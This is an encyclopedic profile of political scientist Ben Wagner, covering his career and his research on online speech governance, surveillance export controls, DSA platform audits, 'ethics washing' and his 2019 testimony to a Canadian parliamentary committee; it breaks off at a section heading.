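# Ben Wagner: career and work from internet freedom to AI governance

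## Education, posts and advisory roles

Ben Wagner is a political scientist who studies how states and companies govern digital technology and how their choices affect human rights. He works at TU Delft and at Inholland, a university of applied sciences, both in the Netherlands, and at IT:U, a new university in Linz, Austria. His early research was on internet censorship and the export of surveillance equipment, but around 2015 he turned to algorithms, and later to AI. People in AI governance probably know him best for a 2018 chapter on companies that use talk of ethics to escape regulation, and for a 2019 article on people who are liable for automated decisions they do not really control.

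Wagner's work relies on the idea of a human rights framework, which means judging a technology by rights that people can claim in law, such as privacy and free expression. He was a member of the expert committee that produced the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017). Under the draft recommendation attached to that report, states must not violate those rights and must also protect people from private parties who might.

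Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own rules, such as a platform's terms of service. The same committee accepted self-regulation only with effective oversight and a way to seek legal redress.

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations and machines that together produce a result. When a social network removes a post, for example, a filter may flag it and a moderator then reviews it, using an interface and company rules that other people created. Anyone who examines only the filter will miss much of what decided the outcome.

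### Degrees and early posts

According to TU Delft, Wagner studied for a Magister Artium in political science, law and statistics at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich from October 2005 to July 2010, and for a master's in public administration at Leiden from September 2009 to August 2010. He passed the master's with distinction. He began a doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence the day after the Leiden course ended, and received it on 3 December 2013. The political scientist Sven Steinmo supervised his thesis on how public and private rules together shape what people can say online.

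Wagner then spent a postdoctoral year at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication in 2013–2014, according to reframe[Tech]'s *Ben Wagner*. Global Voices also mentions early jobs at Human Rights Watch and the European Council on Foreign Relations, and CSH's *Ben Wagner*, a profile from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, adds TU Berlin and Cambridge, but neither gives years. His time at TU Berlin overlapped with his next job, since re:publica's *Ben Wagner*, a speaker profile from 2015, lists him as a visiting fellow there and at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel while he was running a centre of his own.

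### The centre at Viadrina

Wagner founded the Centre for Internet and Human Rights in 2014 at European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). According to its *About us* page, the centre grew out of a feeling among scholars that debates about the internet and human rights were too simple and short on evidence. It took no money from large corporations or national security organisations. This was a sensible rule for researchers studying corporate and state control of the internet, though it probably cost the centre funding. The funders it named were the university, two foundations and the German family ministry.

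The centre's core staff were scholars and doctoral students from international relations, political science, sociology and law. It also had fellows from outside academia, including activists, diplomats and computer scientists. One was Jillian C. York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, according to transmediale's *Jillian C. York*.

The centre published studies of surveillance technology and of network shutdowns in Pakistan, and its work also shows Wagner's turn to algorithms. In March 2015 it held an event in Berlin on the ethics of algorithms, and the Dutch foreign ministry supported the research. The accompanying publication covered topics from radical content to self-driving cars, with contributions from Wagner, York, Zeynep Tufekci and Frederike Kaltheuner. In *Ethics of Algorithms*, Vieth and Bronowicka condensed the material and argued that the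 professionals who design algorithms should join policy-makers in the debate about ethical standards and legal safeguards.

Sources differ slightly on when Wagner stopped running the centre. Global Voices gives 2016, and the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016) still lists him as director at the end of September that year. But according to Berliner Gazette's *Joanna Bronowicka*, Bronowicka led the centre from 2015 to 2018. Either the two shared the job for a while or one of the dates is imprecise. Wagner went on to the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, a think tank that advises the German government and parliament. In 2017 he and Annegret Bendiek published a paper on making states responsible for what they do in cyberspace.

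### Vienna and Advanced Data Protection Control

He soon left Berlin. By 18 September 2017 the Council of Europe listed him as an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna), so he had started that job within the previous twelve months.

Wagner later directed the Privacy & Sustainable Computing Lab at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU). Sarah Spiekermann and Axel Polleres founded the lab, as the launch invitation circulated by Renato Iannella shows. WU lists Sabrina Kirrane as founding director until December 2017, and the researcher Soheil Human signed an e-mail as the lab's director in June 2021 (Human, 2021). Wagner's term therefore lies somewhere between January 2018 and June 2021.

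The lab worked on privacy and the design of information systems. Speakers at its launch came from web standards bodies, privacy groups, law firms and universities. With Till Winkler, Wagner compared the travel times that navigation apps predicted for trips in Vienna. With Paola Lopez and others, he wrote about the algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to sort job seekers. A larger team studied the 2021 German federal election on Twitter and Facebook. It used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, as its standard, although the law was still a proposal at the time. The team won a best-paper award at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences in January 2023.

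The lab's most concrete output was a proposal to replace cookie banners. *Advanced Data Protection Control (ADPC)* (Human, Schrems, Toner and colleagues, 2021) specified a way for browsers and websites to handle consent between them. Wagner's co-authors included Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy activist who founded the organisation noyb.

A website sends the browser a list of the purposes for which it wants personal data. Each entry has a short identifier and a sentence in plain language, for instance that the site wants to analyse visits to improve its product. The browser shows the list in its own uniform window, much as it asks whether a page may use the camera, and the user accepts all, some or none of the entries. The browser can then send back the identifiers of the accepted entries in an HTTP header, a line of technical information sent with every page request, or through an equivalent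 JavaScript interface. It repeats the answer on later requests, so the site does not need to ask again. Users can also withdraw consent and object to direct marketing through the same channel.

Earlier signals such as Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control transmit only a general "no". ADPC can also transmit a "yes" for one site and one purpose, which is the kind of consent European data protection law requires. In noyb's *New browser signal could make cookie banners obsolete*, Schrems gave this as the reason Europe needs more than an opt-out.

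The proposal also allows for whitelists. For example, a newspaper association could publish a list of quality media that users could adopt with one click. But the specification requires specific and informed consent to every request, even where the browser answers automatically, and it is hard to see how a click on somebody else's list would meet that requirement.

A bigger limit is that the protocol cannot force a website to obey. If the site ignores the signal, the user needs a law and a regulator. According to the specification, a browser window might even make things worse, because users may think that the browser enforces their choice. noyb acknowledged this dependence and hoped that the EU's ePrivacy Regulation, then in its final negotiations, would make such signals binding. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal. netidee, the Austrian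 fund that paid part of ADPC's costs, reported that Human presented it to an expert subgroup of the European Data Protection Board in September 2023. The fund had named Human and Schrems as the project's leaders (netidee, 2021), so it would be wrong to treat ADPC as mainly Wagner's invention.

### Delft, Inholland and Linz

Wagner's move to Delft is the worst-documented step in his career. TU Delft gives exact dates for his degrees but no start date for his job. CPDP's *Ben Wagner*, a speaker page from a data protection conference, has "TU Delft" above a biography in which he still runs the Vienna lab, which suggests that he moved directly from Vienna to Delft. The International Institute of Communications' *Ben Wagner (Prof)* lists him as an assistant professor at Delft who already held the Inholland post, so his promotion to associate professor came after September 2021. He was in Delft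 by October 2022. A fair guess is that he started in 2021, give or take a year.

In October 2022, TU Delft (2022) announced the AI Futures Lab on Rights and Justice, directed by Wagner and the design researcher Dave Murray-Rust. Its aim was to work out how the design of AI can support rights and justice, given that badly designed systems can damage human rights "both in a subtle manner and on a large scale". Wagner belongs to the faculty of technology, policy and management, and Murray-Rust to industrial design. TU Delft's *AI Futures lab* also names the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio.

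Much of the lab's programme concerns AI in the workplace. Its researchers believe that plenty of attention goes to how one person uses one device and to large questions such as bias, but little to the relationship between workers and the systems that assist or monitor them. They build prototypes and run workshops where workers and other interested parties try out such relationships, and they aim to produce tools and guidelines for developers.

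TU Delft's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Content Moderation* describes the doctoral projects. Most are about justice in remote or AI-managed work, or about how people and AI systems interact. The one closest to Wagner's earlier research is about how large platforms decide what to remove, and aims to develop sampling methods for testing those decisions against the DSA. He and several Delft colleagues have also published a decision tree that helps organisations work out their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems.

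Wagner has been professor of media, technology and society at Inholland since September 2021. His Dutch title is *lector*, a research professorship at a university of applied sciences. According to Inholland, he and colleagues set up the Digital Rights Research Team there and the Sustainable Media Lab in The Hague. His group's output is less academic than Delft's. One project, *Fabricated*, is a travelling exhibition that uses games to teach visitors about AI and misinformation, and the team reported results from five countries that held elections in 2024. In his inaugural lecture in Amsterdam in May 2023, Wagner called for building digital rights into the core of digital infrastructure.

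Wagner has been professor of human rights and technology at IT:U in Linz since 2025. His group there combines social science, computer science and law. IT:U's *PhD Student Human Rights & Technology* advertised two doctoral positions from March 2026. According to the advertisement, the themes include measuring how companies and public bodies interpret and apply the law, and the students will work closely with the Delft lab.

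All three posts were current in the summer of 2026, when IT:U's *Ben Wagner* and Inholland's *Onderzoek Ben Wagner* each listed the other two institutions. There is no sign of a change since, and TU Delft lists the Inholland appointment as running until 31 August 2028. Both summer profiles describe him at Delft only as director of the lab, while TU Delft itself gives his rank as associate professor. It is unclear how he now divides his week. TU Delft's *B. (Ben) Wagner*, which predates the Linz appointment, listed three days at Delft and two at Inholland, leaving no working day for a third professorship.

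### Advisory roles

Wagner sits on the advisory board of *Patterns*, a data science journal, and on the policy advisory board of ECHOES, a European project to build a shared cloud for cultural heritage research. He is also a visiting researcher with the Human Centred Computing Group at Oxford.

Wagner formerly sat on the advisory group of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. He has most likely also left the international scientific committee of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a publicly funded research programme. TU Delft's biography of him lists the role, but IT:U's otherwise almost identical one leaves it out.

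He served on the Council of Europe's committee of experts on internet intermediaries in 2016 and 2017 and was rapporteur for its study of algorithms and human rights, published in 2018. CSH also calls him an expert adviser to the European Parliament, the European Commission, UNESCO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. His work for the Parliament seems to have consisted of individual commissions, and the client was not always the institution as a whole. For example, he and four co-authors wrote a 2021 report on biometric mass surveillance for the Greens/EFA group.

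### Co-authors and the Research Handbook

Wagner has kept working with several of the same people as he changed posts. Matthias Kettemann, a lawyer at the University of Innsbruck and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, was the other rapporteur on the Council of Europe committee, responsible for its recommendation on intermediaries. He and Wagner have since worked together on what German and Austrian law allows people to say online. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, who used to publish as Kilian Vieth, worked with Wagner during the Viadrina years and is now at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. Marie-Therese Sekwenz first appears in IT:U's *Publications* in 2020 and has become perhaps his most regular co-author. She was first author of their 2025 paper on auditing platforms under the DSA. Johanne Kübler worked with him on the German election study and again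 on human participation in automated decisions.

Wagner, Kettemann and Vieth-Ditlmann edited the *Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology* (Edward Elgar, 2019), in which academics and practitioners discuss how to protect human rights as technology changes. A second edition with new and updated chapters came out in 2025. Susannah Montgomery of Inholland joined the original three in writing its opening chapter, *Introduction to the Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology* (Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues, 2025). Wagner also wrote a chapter with Montgomery on the digital sovereignty of European museums, archives and similar institutions. His chapter with Stéphanie Horth returns to export controls on surveillance technology, one of his oldest subjects, and extends it from Europe to China and India.

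## Research on online speech and surveillance technology

### Expression governance and the global default

Wagner came to export controls while working on the broader question of who decides what people can say on the internet. In his doctoral thesis, *Governing internet expression* (2013), he studied liberal democracies and global companies in North America and Europe. In the book version, *Global free expression* (2016), he calls the subject "expression governance", meaning the practices by which states and companies decide what people can say online.

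Wagner focused more on what these actors do than on the norms they profess. The two can differ greatly. For example, Facebook may delete a post under its terms of service even if American law protects it, and the deletion matters more to the person who wrote the post than the legal protection does. In a journal article with the same year and main title as the thesis, Wagner compared American content rules with Facebook's and treated both as systems of regulation.

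Wagner begins the book by arguing that the internet's infrastructure gained "disciplinary capacity" over two decades, meaning that the people who run it became much better able to watch and shape what passes through it. One example is deep packet inspection, the subject of a paper he wrote in 2009, which uses equipment that reads the contents of internet traffic as well as its destination address. Most people learned how far this capacity had grown only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

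In Wagner's account, professional communities, not the equipment, determine what to block, according to their own sense of what is appropriate. In *Governing Internet Expression*, a chapter of the book, Wagner (2016) argues that some of the rules come from legislation but the vast majority are private norms, which companies define, manage and carry out through agreements with one another. The result is what Wagner calls the global default, a set of worldwide limits on online speech that no single actor controls.

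The book's chapter on public regulation concentrates on pornography and child sexual abuse material. The latter is a useful illustration because nearly everyone agrees on the goal. In the United States, companies report such material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a private non-profit that does work one might expect of the police. It seems a good example of the "quasi-public NGOs" that Wagner mentions in the thesis. A company can delete an image within minutes, whereas an investigator has to find the uploader and persuade a court, perhaps in another country. Understandably, everyone involved would rather regulate the technical system than the person, a preference that Wagner considers a key support of the global default. This preference is easy to defend for these images, but companies can just as easily delete a post whose legality is in dispute,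 and the lack of a court decision matters much more in that case.

Wagner uses the term "legitimacy theatre" for performances that make weakly institutionalised, largely private governance look legitimate. These performances keep institutions weak and states marginal, while companies coordinate extensively.

In *Internet & Human Rights in Foreign Policy*, Wagner, Gollatz and Calderaro (2014) traced the conferences on the internet and human rights that foreign ministries held between 2010 and 2012. They concluded that the participants shared a language of rights but had different agendas. At The Hague in December 2011, for instance, Hillary Clinton gave the opening speech, followed by Google's Eric Schmidt. Speakers came from more than 25 countries, but the programme covered only free expression, leaving out privacy and surveillance.

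Theatre may still have consequences. In July 2012 the UN Human Rights Council affirmed for the first time that people have the same rights online as offline. More than 80 states supported the resolution, and activists can quote it against those governments. Wagner's concept would be more useful with a test for telling theatre from the slow beginning of a real institution, since the two can look identical for years.

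"Global" is also a broad claim to make from evidence on two continents. China, most obviously, imposes much tighter limits on its own platforms. The claim holds if "default" is read in the software sense, as the setting that applies until somebody changes it. And "no single actor" does not rule out a handful of very powerful ones. The publisher's description of Wagner's book refers to "a few key private and public actors", which is a more hopeful picture, because a legislature can regulate a few companies. The EU has since done so, and the part of the theory about minimal state involvement now describes Europe less well than it did in 2013.

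### Tunisia and Pakistan

Under President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, the Tunisian state could block online content without any such private consensus. All fixed-line internet traffic passed through the facilities of a state agency, the ATI. According to the OpenNet Initiative (2009), a research project on internet filtering, the government ran SmartFilter on the agency's servers, a program sold by the American company Secure Computing. This let it apply the same blocks to all eleven of the country's internet providers.

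In *I Have Understood You*, Wagner (2011) described how the Tunisian government used its powers during the uprising that began in December 2010. The number of blocked websites doubled in a few weeks. The authorities broke into activists' Facebook accounts, and on 7 January 2011 they detained bloggers and journalists. On 13 January, Ben Ali promised on television to end censorship, and within hours every blocked site was available again. Wagner called this "push-button autocracy". The speed of the change implies that the government had a very efficient system for imposing censorship.

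In *Push-button-autocracy in Tunisia*, Wagner (2012) examined what made internet censorship possible there: the architecture of the network, the institutions that ran it, the division of labour within the censorship system and the international technology market. The market matters for the rest of his work because Tunisia could buy its filter from abroad instead of developing one.

The speed of the change is good evidence that the state had central control of web filtering. Satellite television was harder to control because officials could not remove dishes from houses all over the country. People who could not open YouTube still saw the protests on Al-Jazeera, which also used material from the internet. There were 95 mobile phone subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, and the police could listen to any call. During his field research, Wagner found that calls sometimes dropped after too many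 sensitive words. Yet the Tunisian government did not shut down parts of the network, as Egypt and Libya did, and Wagner could not explain why.

He also claimed that internet controls and protest "co-evolved". His evidence is mostly that both intensified in the same weeks. It is reasonable to infer that the government was reacting to the demonstrations, but it is much harder to tell whether the tighter controls brought more people onto the streets, and he does not settle that question in the article.

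*Security v Access* (2015), which Wagner wrote with Lucy Purdon and Arsalan Ashraf, is a case study of mobile network shutdowns in Pakistan and the operator Telenor Pakistan. IT:U also lists a 2018 publication on the subject. Tunisia had avoided such shutdowns. Export restrictions may not protect speech from them, because a government can order an operator to switch off its network without importing filtering technology.

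### Export controls

When governments buy their tools abroad, the seller's government can put a product on a control list, so that the exporter has to apply for a licence and officials can look at the buyer before they decide. In 2012, Wagner wrote a study for the European Parliament on the lessons of the Arab uprisings. In another study, for the Parliament's human rights subcommittee, Wagner (2015) and three co-authors concluded that the EU should promote digital rights in other countries' laws and in its own digital strategies.

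Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner made the most detailed early proposal in *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance* (2014). They examined the rules of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that these had not kept up with a market that the *Wall Street Journal* had put at about $5 billion a year. They chose these countries because states with large market shares have to act together. If only one refuses a sale, the customer can go to another.

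Wagner and his co-authors wanted narrow controls on surveillance products, with regular updates and advice from people outside government. They wanted to keep these separate from existing encryption controls. Britain had used its encryption controls to restrict FinFisher, a spyware product. This worked for the moment, but Wagner and his co-authors thought governments should loosen encryption controls so that people could protect themselves, and each loosening would have weakened the restriction on spyware.

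The main international forum for this is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The list is binding only once a government writes it into national law. In December 2013 the 41 participating states added "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic. Maurer and colleagues welcomed this as an important step, but pointed out that Wassenaar did not oblige governments to consider human rights when deciding on a licence.

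The strongest opposition came from people who look for security flaws to get them fixed. One of the new entries covered technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher who discovers a flaw may write code to demonstrate it and share the details with colleagues abroad, and a spyware company could use the same knowledge. On a broad reading of the entry, the researcher would need an export licence. The US Department of Commerce proposed an especially broad reading, and after protests the American delegation negotiated a narrower text in December 2017.

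This was a serious objection, and Wagner's side of the debate had reason to expect it. Maurer and colleagues had themselves warned of the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Wagner and Horth (2025), in *Digital technologies, human rights and global trade?*, write that some programs still contained the weak "export-grade" encryption decades later, which attackers could exploit. The United States had persuaded other Wassenaar members to restrict encryption in 1998. It relaxed its own rules barely thirteen months later, but other states kept using the common list to justify their restrictions.

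Wagner and Horth nevertheless think export controls have become a powerful way to bring human rights into trade. One reason they give is that countries follow the Wassenaar list even when they had no say in writing it. India did so for years before it joined in December 2017. China is still not a member, but its own dual-use list had 816 items in January 2015, compared with just over 1,000 on Wassenaar's. Wagner and Horth attribute this to a wish to look responsible and a real interest in limiting the spread of dangerous goods.

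The item counts show that Wassenaar's norms have spread, but they are little help in judging whether officials would refuse to license a surveillance system for a friendly government. Wagner and Horth acknowledge that Chinese enforcement is weak and seldom touches large state-owned firms. Journalists have since alleged that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, exported censorship technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025). The French company Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but denied any connection with the surveillance function. If the allegation is true, a customer refused such technology by Europe can buy it from China instead.

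Europe is the better test of the argument because its law now contains much of what Wagner and others asked for. The final regulation took effect in September 2021, although Wagner and Horth's chapter still treats the European Commission's 2016 proposal as pending. Under the regulation, companies may need a licence even for surveillance products that are not on any list. Governments have to consider the destination's human rights record, and the Commission must publish yearly figures on licences.

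For *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 EU member states. It found that governments routinely allowed surveillance technology exports to countries with well-documented abuses, including sales from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. It blames the regulation for only requiring governments to "consider" human rights, and Commission guidelines from January 2024 for leaving the public figures too vague to be of much use. The regulation's first evaluation was due to begin by September 2026.

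Wagner was right that export law could include human rights language, but so far his expectations of its effect have proved too optimistic. To address the secrecy, Wagner and Horth want Wassenaar to open its meetings to outsiders and all members to publish their licensing decisions, as Britain and Finland do. They would also admit more exporters, including China and Israel. That proposal is riskier, since Wassenaar works by consensus and each new member can block a change. In the long run they would prefer to add dual-use goods to the legally binding UN Arms Trade Treaty, but they expect this to take decades.

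### Complaint figures and platform audits

Wagner's work on social media also deals with official figures that reveal too little. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to handle complaints about illegal posts and to publish regular reports on them. With Krisztina Rozgonyi, Marie-Therese Sekwenz, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, Wagner examined Facebook and Twitter under that law in *Regulating Transparency?* (2020). The number of complaints a company reports depends on how much illegal material its site carries, but also on how easily users can find the complaint form and whether the company counts a complaint under this law or under its own rules. A low number might therefore mean that the site carries little illegal material or that the form is hard to find.

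In 2021 Wagner and Lubos Kuklis proposed that third-party "auditing intermediaries" verify the data platforms report. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives this job to independent auditors, in practice often large accounting firms hired by the platform.

The strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Every year they have to assess the risks that their services create in four areas:

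- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, public health and personal well-being

Platforms must then reduce the risks they find. The auditors check whether a platform has met its legal duties, including these. If they find a failure, the platform must correct it and document what it did.

*Doing Audits Right?* (2025), by Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues including Wagner, compared how the first risk assessments and audits used samples of content or decisions. Snapchat's assessment was the most informative. The company draws random samples every day to estimate how much of its content breaks the rules, and gives a margin of error of 5%. YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules but did not explain how large its samples were. Meta mentioned little beyond "continuous testing".

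Audit firms also differed in how they chose sample sizes. KPMG took larger samples where it saw more risk, while Deloitte sometimes relied on the auditor's judgement and did not name the mathematical models it used. EY was more open, disclosing that it generally tested 25 cases from any population larger than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception.

A sample of 25 is small for a platform that makes millions of decisions. If a safeguard fails in 5% of cases, a random sample of 25 will still contain no failures about 28% of the time (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28). Such a sample may be acceptable for checking whether a routine procedure exists and usually works, but it is a poor way to find out how often moderators make mistakes about hate speech. Sekwenz and colleagues add that EY's reports do not make clear which characteristics the firm tested or which risks they related to.

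Their own proposal begins with choosing the right sample. Auditors can look at content before moderation to see what users try to post, or afterwards to see what remains visible. To judge whether a platform removed the right posts, they also need the deleted ones, which outside researchers usually cannot get. A simple random sample gives every post the same chance of selection, so it may contain very few posts in a small language or from the weeks before an election. Auditors can address this by dividing the material into groups, for instance by country or type of content, and sampling each group separately.

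The auditors then need people to judge the posts. In the paper's method, legal content analysis, experts first write a codebook for each risk, which for illegal content would list the relevant legal provisions. At least two coders classify every item, and the auditors measure how often they agree. A panel of specialists settles disagreements. Coders also need to see the conversation around a post, since "yes, let's do that" looks harmless unless they can see that it answers an antisemitic remark.

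This method would clearly improve on unexplained samples, because a regulator could see how the auditors reached their result and another team could repeat the exercise. It would also be expensive. Four risk areas in 27 member states make 108 combinations, even before separating videos from comments or one language from another. The paper acknowledges that such groups can become too small to interpret, and it offers no universal sample size. It also does not test the full method on a platform's data, so the cost and reliability remain uncertain.

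Agreement between coders also has limits, since two lawyers may make the same mistake and national laws differ on what is illegal. For elections or public health, there is often no legal provision to apply, and the paper acknowledges that auditors would have to design separate criteria. Some of the harm may not be visible in individual posts. A recommendation system can show millions of people one side of an argument using only lawful posts, and coders who read those posts one by one would find nothing wrong. Auditors would have to test the recommendation system itself, or at least weight their samples by how many people saw each post.

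## The argument that ethics can displace regulation

The EU makes platforms pay for independent audits because legislators decided not to rely on the companies' own promises. In 2018, it was still unsettled whether to rely on such promises for AI, and statements of ethical principles were multiplying. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites a survey of 36 prominent statements of this kind, two from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Wagner suspected that many of them served to keep legislators from regulating AI.

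### The 2018 chapter

Wagner made this argument in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), a five-page chapter. It starts with policy-makers who agree that something must be done about technology but do not know what. Ethics appeals to them as the easy option, and it lets companies present the self-regulation they already practise as ethics. Wagner adds that this is unfair to the many people who think hard about ethical frameworks. His complaint is about how others use the word "ethics" in politics.

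His first example is the AI company Google DeepMind, which had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people in Britain without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed that the company behaved ethically, and blamed the British government for the data sharing. The story illustrates well how a company can sincerely consider itself ethical and still have no answer when asked whether it obeyed the law. It is weaker as evidence, because it rests on one person's remarks on one panel, and she was partly right. In 2017 the British data protection regulator had ruled against the hospital trust that supplied the records, because the trust was legally responsible for them.

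Wagner then turns to governments. In 2018 the European Commission announced that it would draft ethics guidelines for AI "on the basis of" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already binding law, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for the Charter to be implemented. The guidelines would also build on a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. That group's principles included human dignity, which is in the Charter. But Wagner objects that they added sustainability, which he considers unrelated to fundamental rights, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

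In his view, this turns fundamental rights into "potential" ones. Nobody can go to court over a breach of an ethics guideline. The Commission threatened stricter rules if the soft approach failed, but it did not specify what would count as failure or what the law would contain. Companies would therefore have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before anyone made them binding. Wagner asks, half seriously, whether people who care about these rights ought to start violating the guidelines.

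This argument is clever but overstates the case a little. The guidelines did not take away any legal claim that people already had. One answer to his question about the Charter is that it binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law, but generally not private companies, so somebody had to translate it into duties for companies. Wagner would reply that this is what legislation is for, and the EU did eventually pass the AI Act in 2024. So here the turn to ethics at most delayed binding rules, and the years of discussion may even have helped prepare them.

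Wagner took both terms in the chapter's subtitle from others, though people often credit him with them. In his first footnote, he cites a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018 for "ethics washing", which means displaying ethical commitments to look responsible or avoid binding rules. *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) cites a report from 2016 that already used the term. "Ethics shopping", or choosing whichever ethical framework is most convenient, comes from the European Group on Ethics, which warned of it as a danger of patchy regulation.

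Wagner's own contribution is a way to tell serious commitments from the rest. He calls an approach "thick" if it meets at least six criteria, and "thin" otherwise, and he applies the same standard to ethical and human rights approaches:

1. It involves all relevant stakeholders from outside, early and regularly.
2. It provides for external and independent oversight, though not necessarily by a public body.
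3. It has transparent procedures that show why the organisation made its decisions.
4. It has a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, and can plausibly justify choosing some values, ethics and rights over others.
5. It does not substitute ethics for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

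The list partly supplies the test that Wagner's earlier idea of legitimacy theatre lacked. The requirement about conflicts with the law is probably the most useful, because anyone can check it by reading the document. Stakeholder involvement is much easier to fake, and Wagner does not explain how much is enough.

### Google's ethics council

Wagner concluded that his own examples, DeepMind and the Commission, had failed to deal with many of the points on the list, but he did not go through it point by point. Google's 2019 AI ethics council, which he later mentioned to Canadian MPs, can be checked against the list more carefully.

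Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti writes in *Technology Ethics in Action* that 2,556 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her opposition to LGBT rights. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it.

The public record is enough to show that the council failed on participation and oversight. Its members came from outside Google, but thousands of the company's staff objected within days, so Google can hardly have consulted widely before choosing them. The council also lasted only a week, which was too short for it to engage regularly with anyone. Its oversight was not independent, because it had only an advisory role and Google could abolish it at any time.

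The result on standards is mixed. Google had already published AI principles, for instance that its systems should be socially beneficial and should not reinforce bias, so the council would have had standards to start from. Whether Google could justify choosing those values over others is debatable. The other three criteria cannot be judged fairly because the council never reached a decision that would show whether it explained its reasons, treated its advice as a replacement for people's rights, or deferred to the law in a conflict.

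### Testimony in Canada

On 30 April 2019, Wagner gave evidence by teleconference to the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. The other witness was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the Mila institute in Montreal. In the official transcript, *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2019), Wagner warns against "ethics squashing", almost certainly a mishearing of "ethics washing".

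He was more conciliatory with the MPs than in the chapter. He told them that ethical frameworks and governance should not be "played off against each other", and that both could work in parallel as long as ethics did not override the law. He made the same point about rights, which people often rank by placing free expression above privacy, or privacy above free assembly. He worried that some ethical principles might fall below the UN's existing framework on business and human rights, which he already considered weak.

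Wagner also told the committee that he thought the main danger was AI concentrating a lot of power in very few hands, "not a Terminator-like scenario" in which robots take over the world. He argued that parliaments exist to deal with exactly this kind of concentration of power.

Bengio went further, answering "No" when the MP Raj Saini asked whether the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence beyond the human level, was real, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #145 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He called a machine takeover very unlikely and research on preventing one very marginal, though he was glad somebody was doing it. Wagner's connection had failed a moment earlier, so he did not answer.

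These views date from 2019. Bengio has since publicly changed his mind, and in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Wagner returned to the subject briefly in the 2021 article, where he and Delacroix complain that policy-makers seem more concerned about artificial general intelligence taking over the world than about machine learning in criminal justice. Their evidence is thin, since the news report they cite for the takeover fear is from 2014 and is about the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was not a policy-maker. Both of Wagner's remarks predate ChatGPT. No later statement from him on catastrophic risk has been found, including in the published account of a panel he joined in 2026, so it is unclear whether he still holds this view. Worrying about concentrated power is compatible with worrying about loss of control, because a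 few companies racing each other could produce both.

Most of the MPs' questions were about what to regulate. Nathaniel Erskine-Smith suggested that companies should have to file assessments of their algorithms' impact, much as listed companies file reports with the American securities regulator, and face sanctions if they left things out. Wagner agreed in principle. He wanted thresholds to avoid stifling innovation, but pointed out that a very small company can hold a great deal of data, so size alone would be a poor measure. He also thought that explaining an algorithm was not enough, that somebody had to be accountable for what it did, and that users of a social network needed a way to appeal and an outside body to settle disputes. He advised acting early because organisations come to depend on their automated systems and then find it very hard to get rid of them.

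Peter Kent reported that Facebook had hinted it might invest less in Montreal if Canada tightened its rules. Wagner dismissed such threats as futile. He was willing to accept "slightly less" economic growth in return for leadership on human rights.

Charlie Angus asked about the 2018 chapter. Wagner replied that he wanted people either to do human rights and governance or to take ethics seriously, and he listed five of his six criteria from memory, leaving out the one about conflicts with the law. He also exempted the Montreal Declaration, a set of ten principles for responsible AI that Bengio had helped to write, perhaps partly out of courtesy to a fellow witness. The declaration does well on participation. Bengio described workshops in libraries where citizens discussed a draft, which the drafters then changed. But neither witness mentioned any independent oversight, and two years later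 Wagner and Delacroix included the declaration in a survey meant to show that AI manifestos lack institutions to back them up.

When Kent asked whether the world needed enforceable treaties on AI, Bengio and Wagner disagreed somewhat. Bengio thought it should move in that direction, since even diluted rules are better than none. Wagner supported the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons but otherwise preferred to work sector by sector, for example by updating campaign finance law to take account of automation. In his experience, rules for all of AI never quite fit the task. The EU nevertheless chose a general law, the AI Act, whose duties vary with the risk. Saini asked about "quasi-automation", Wagner's term for decisions that a human only rubber-stamps.

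### Bietti's objection

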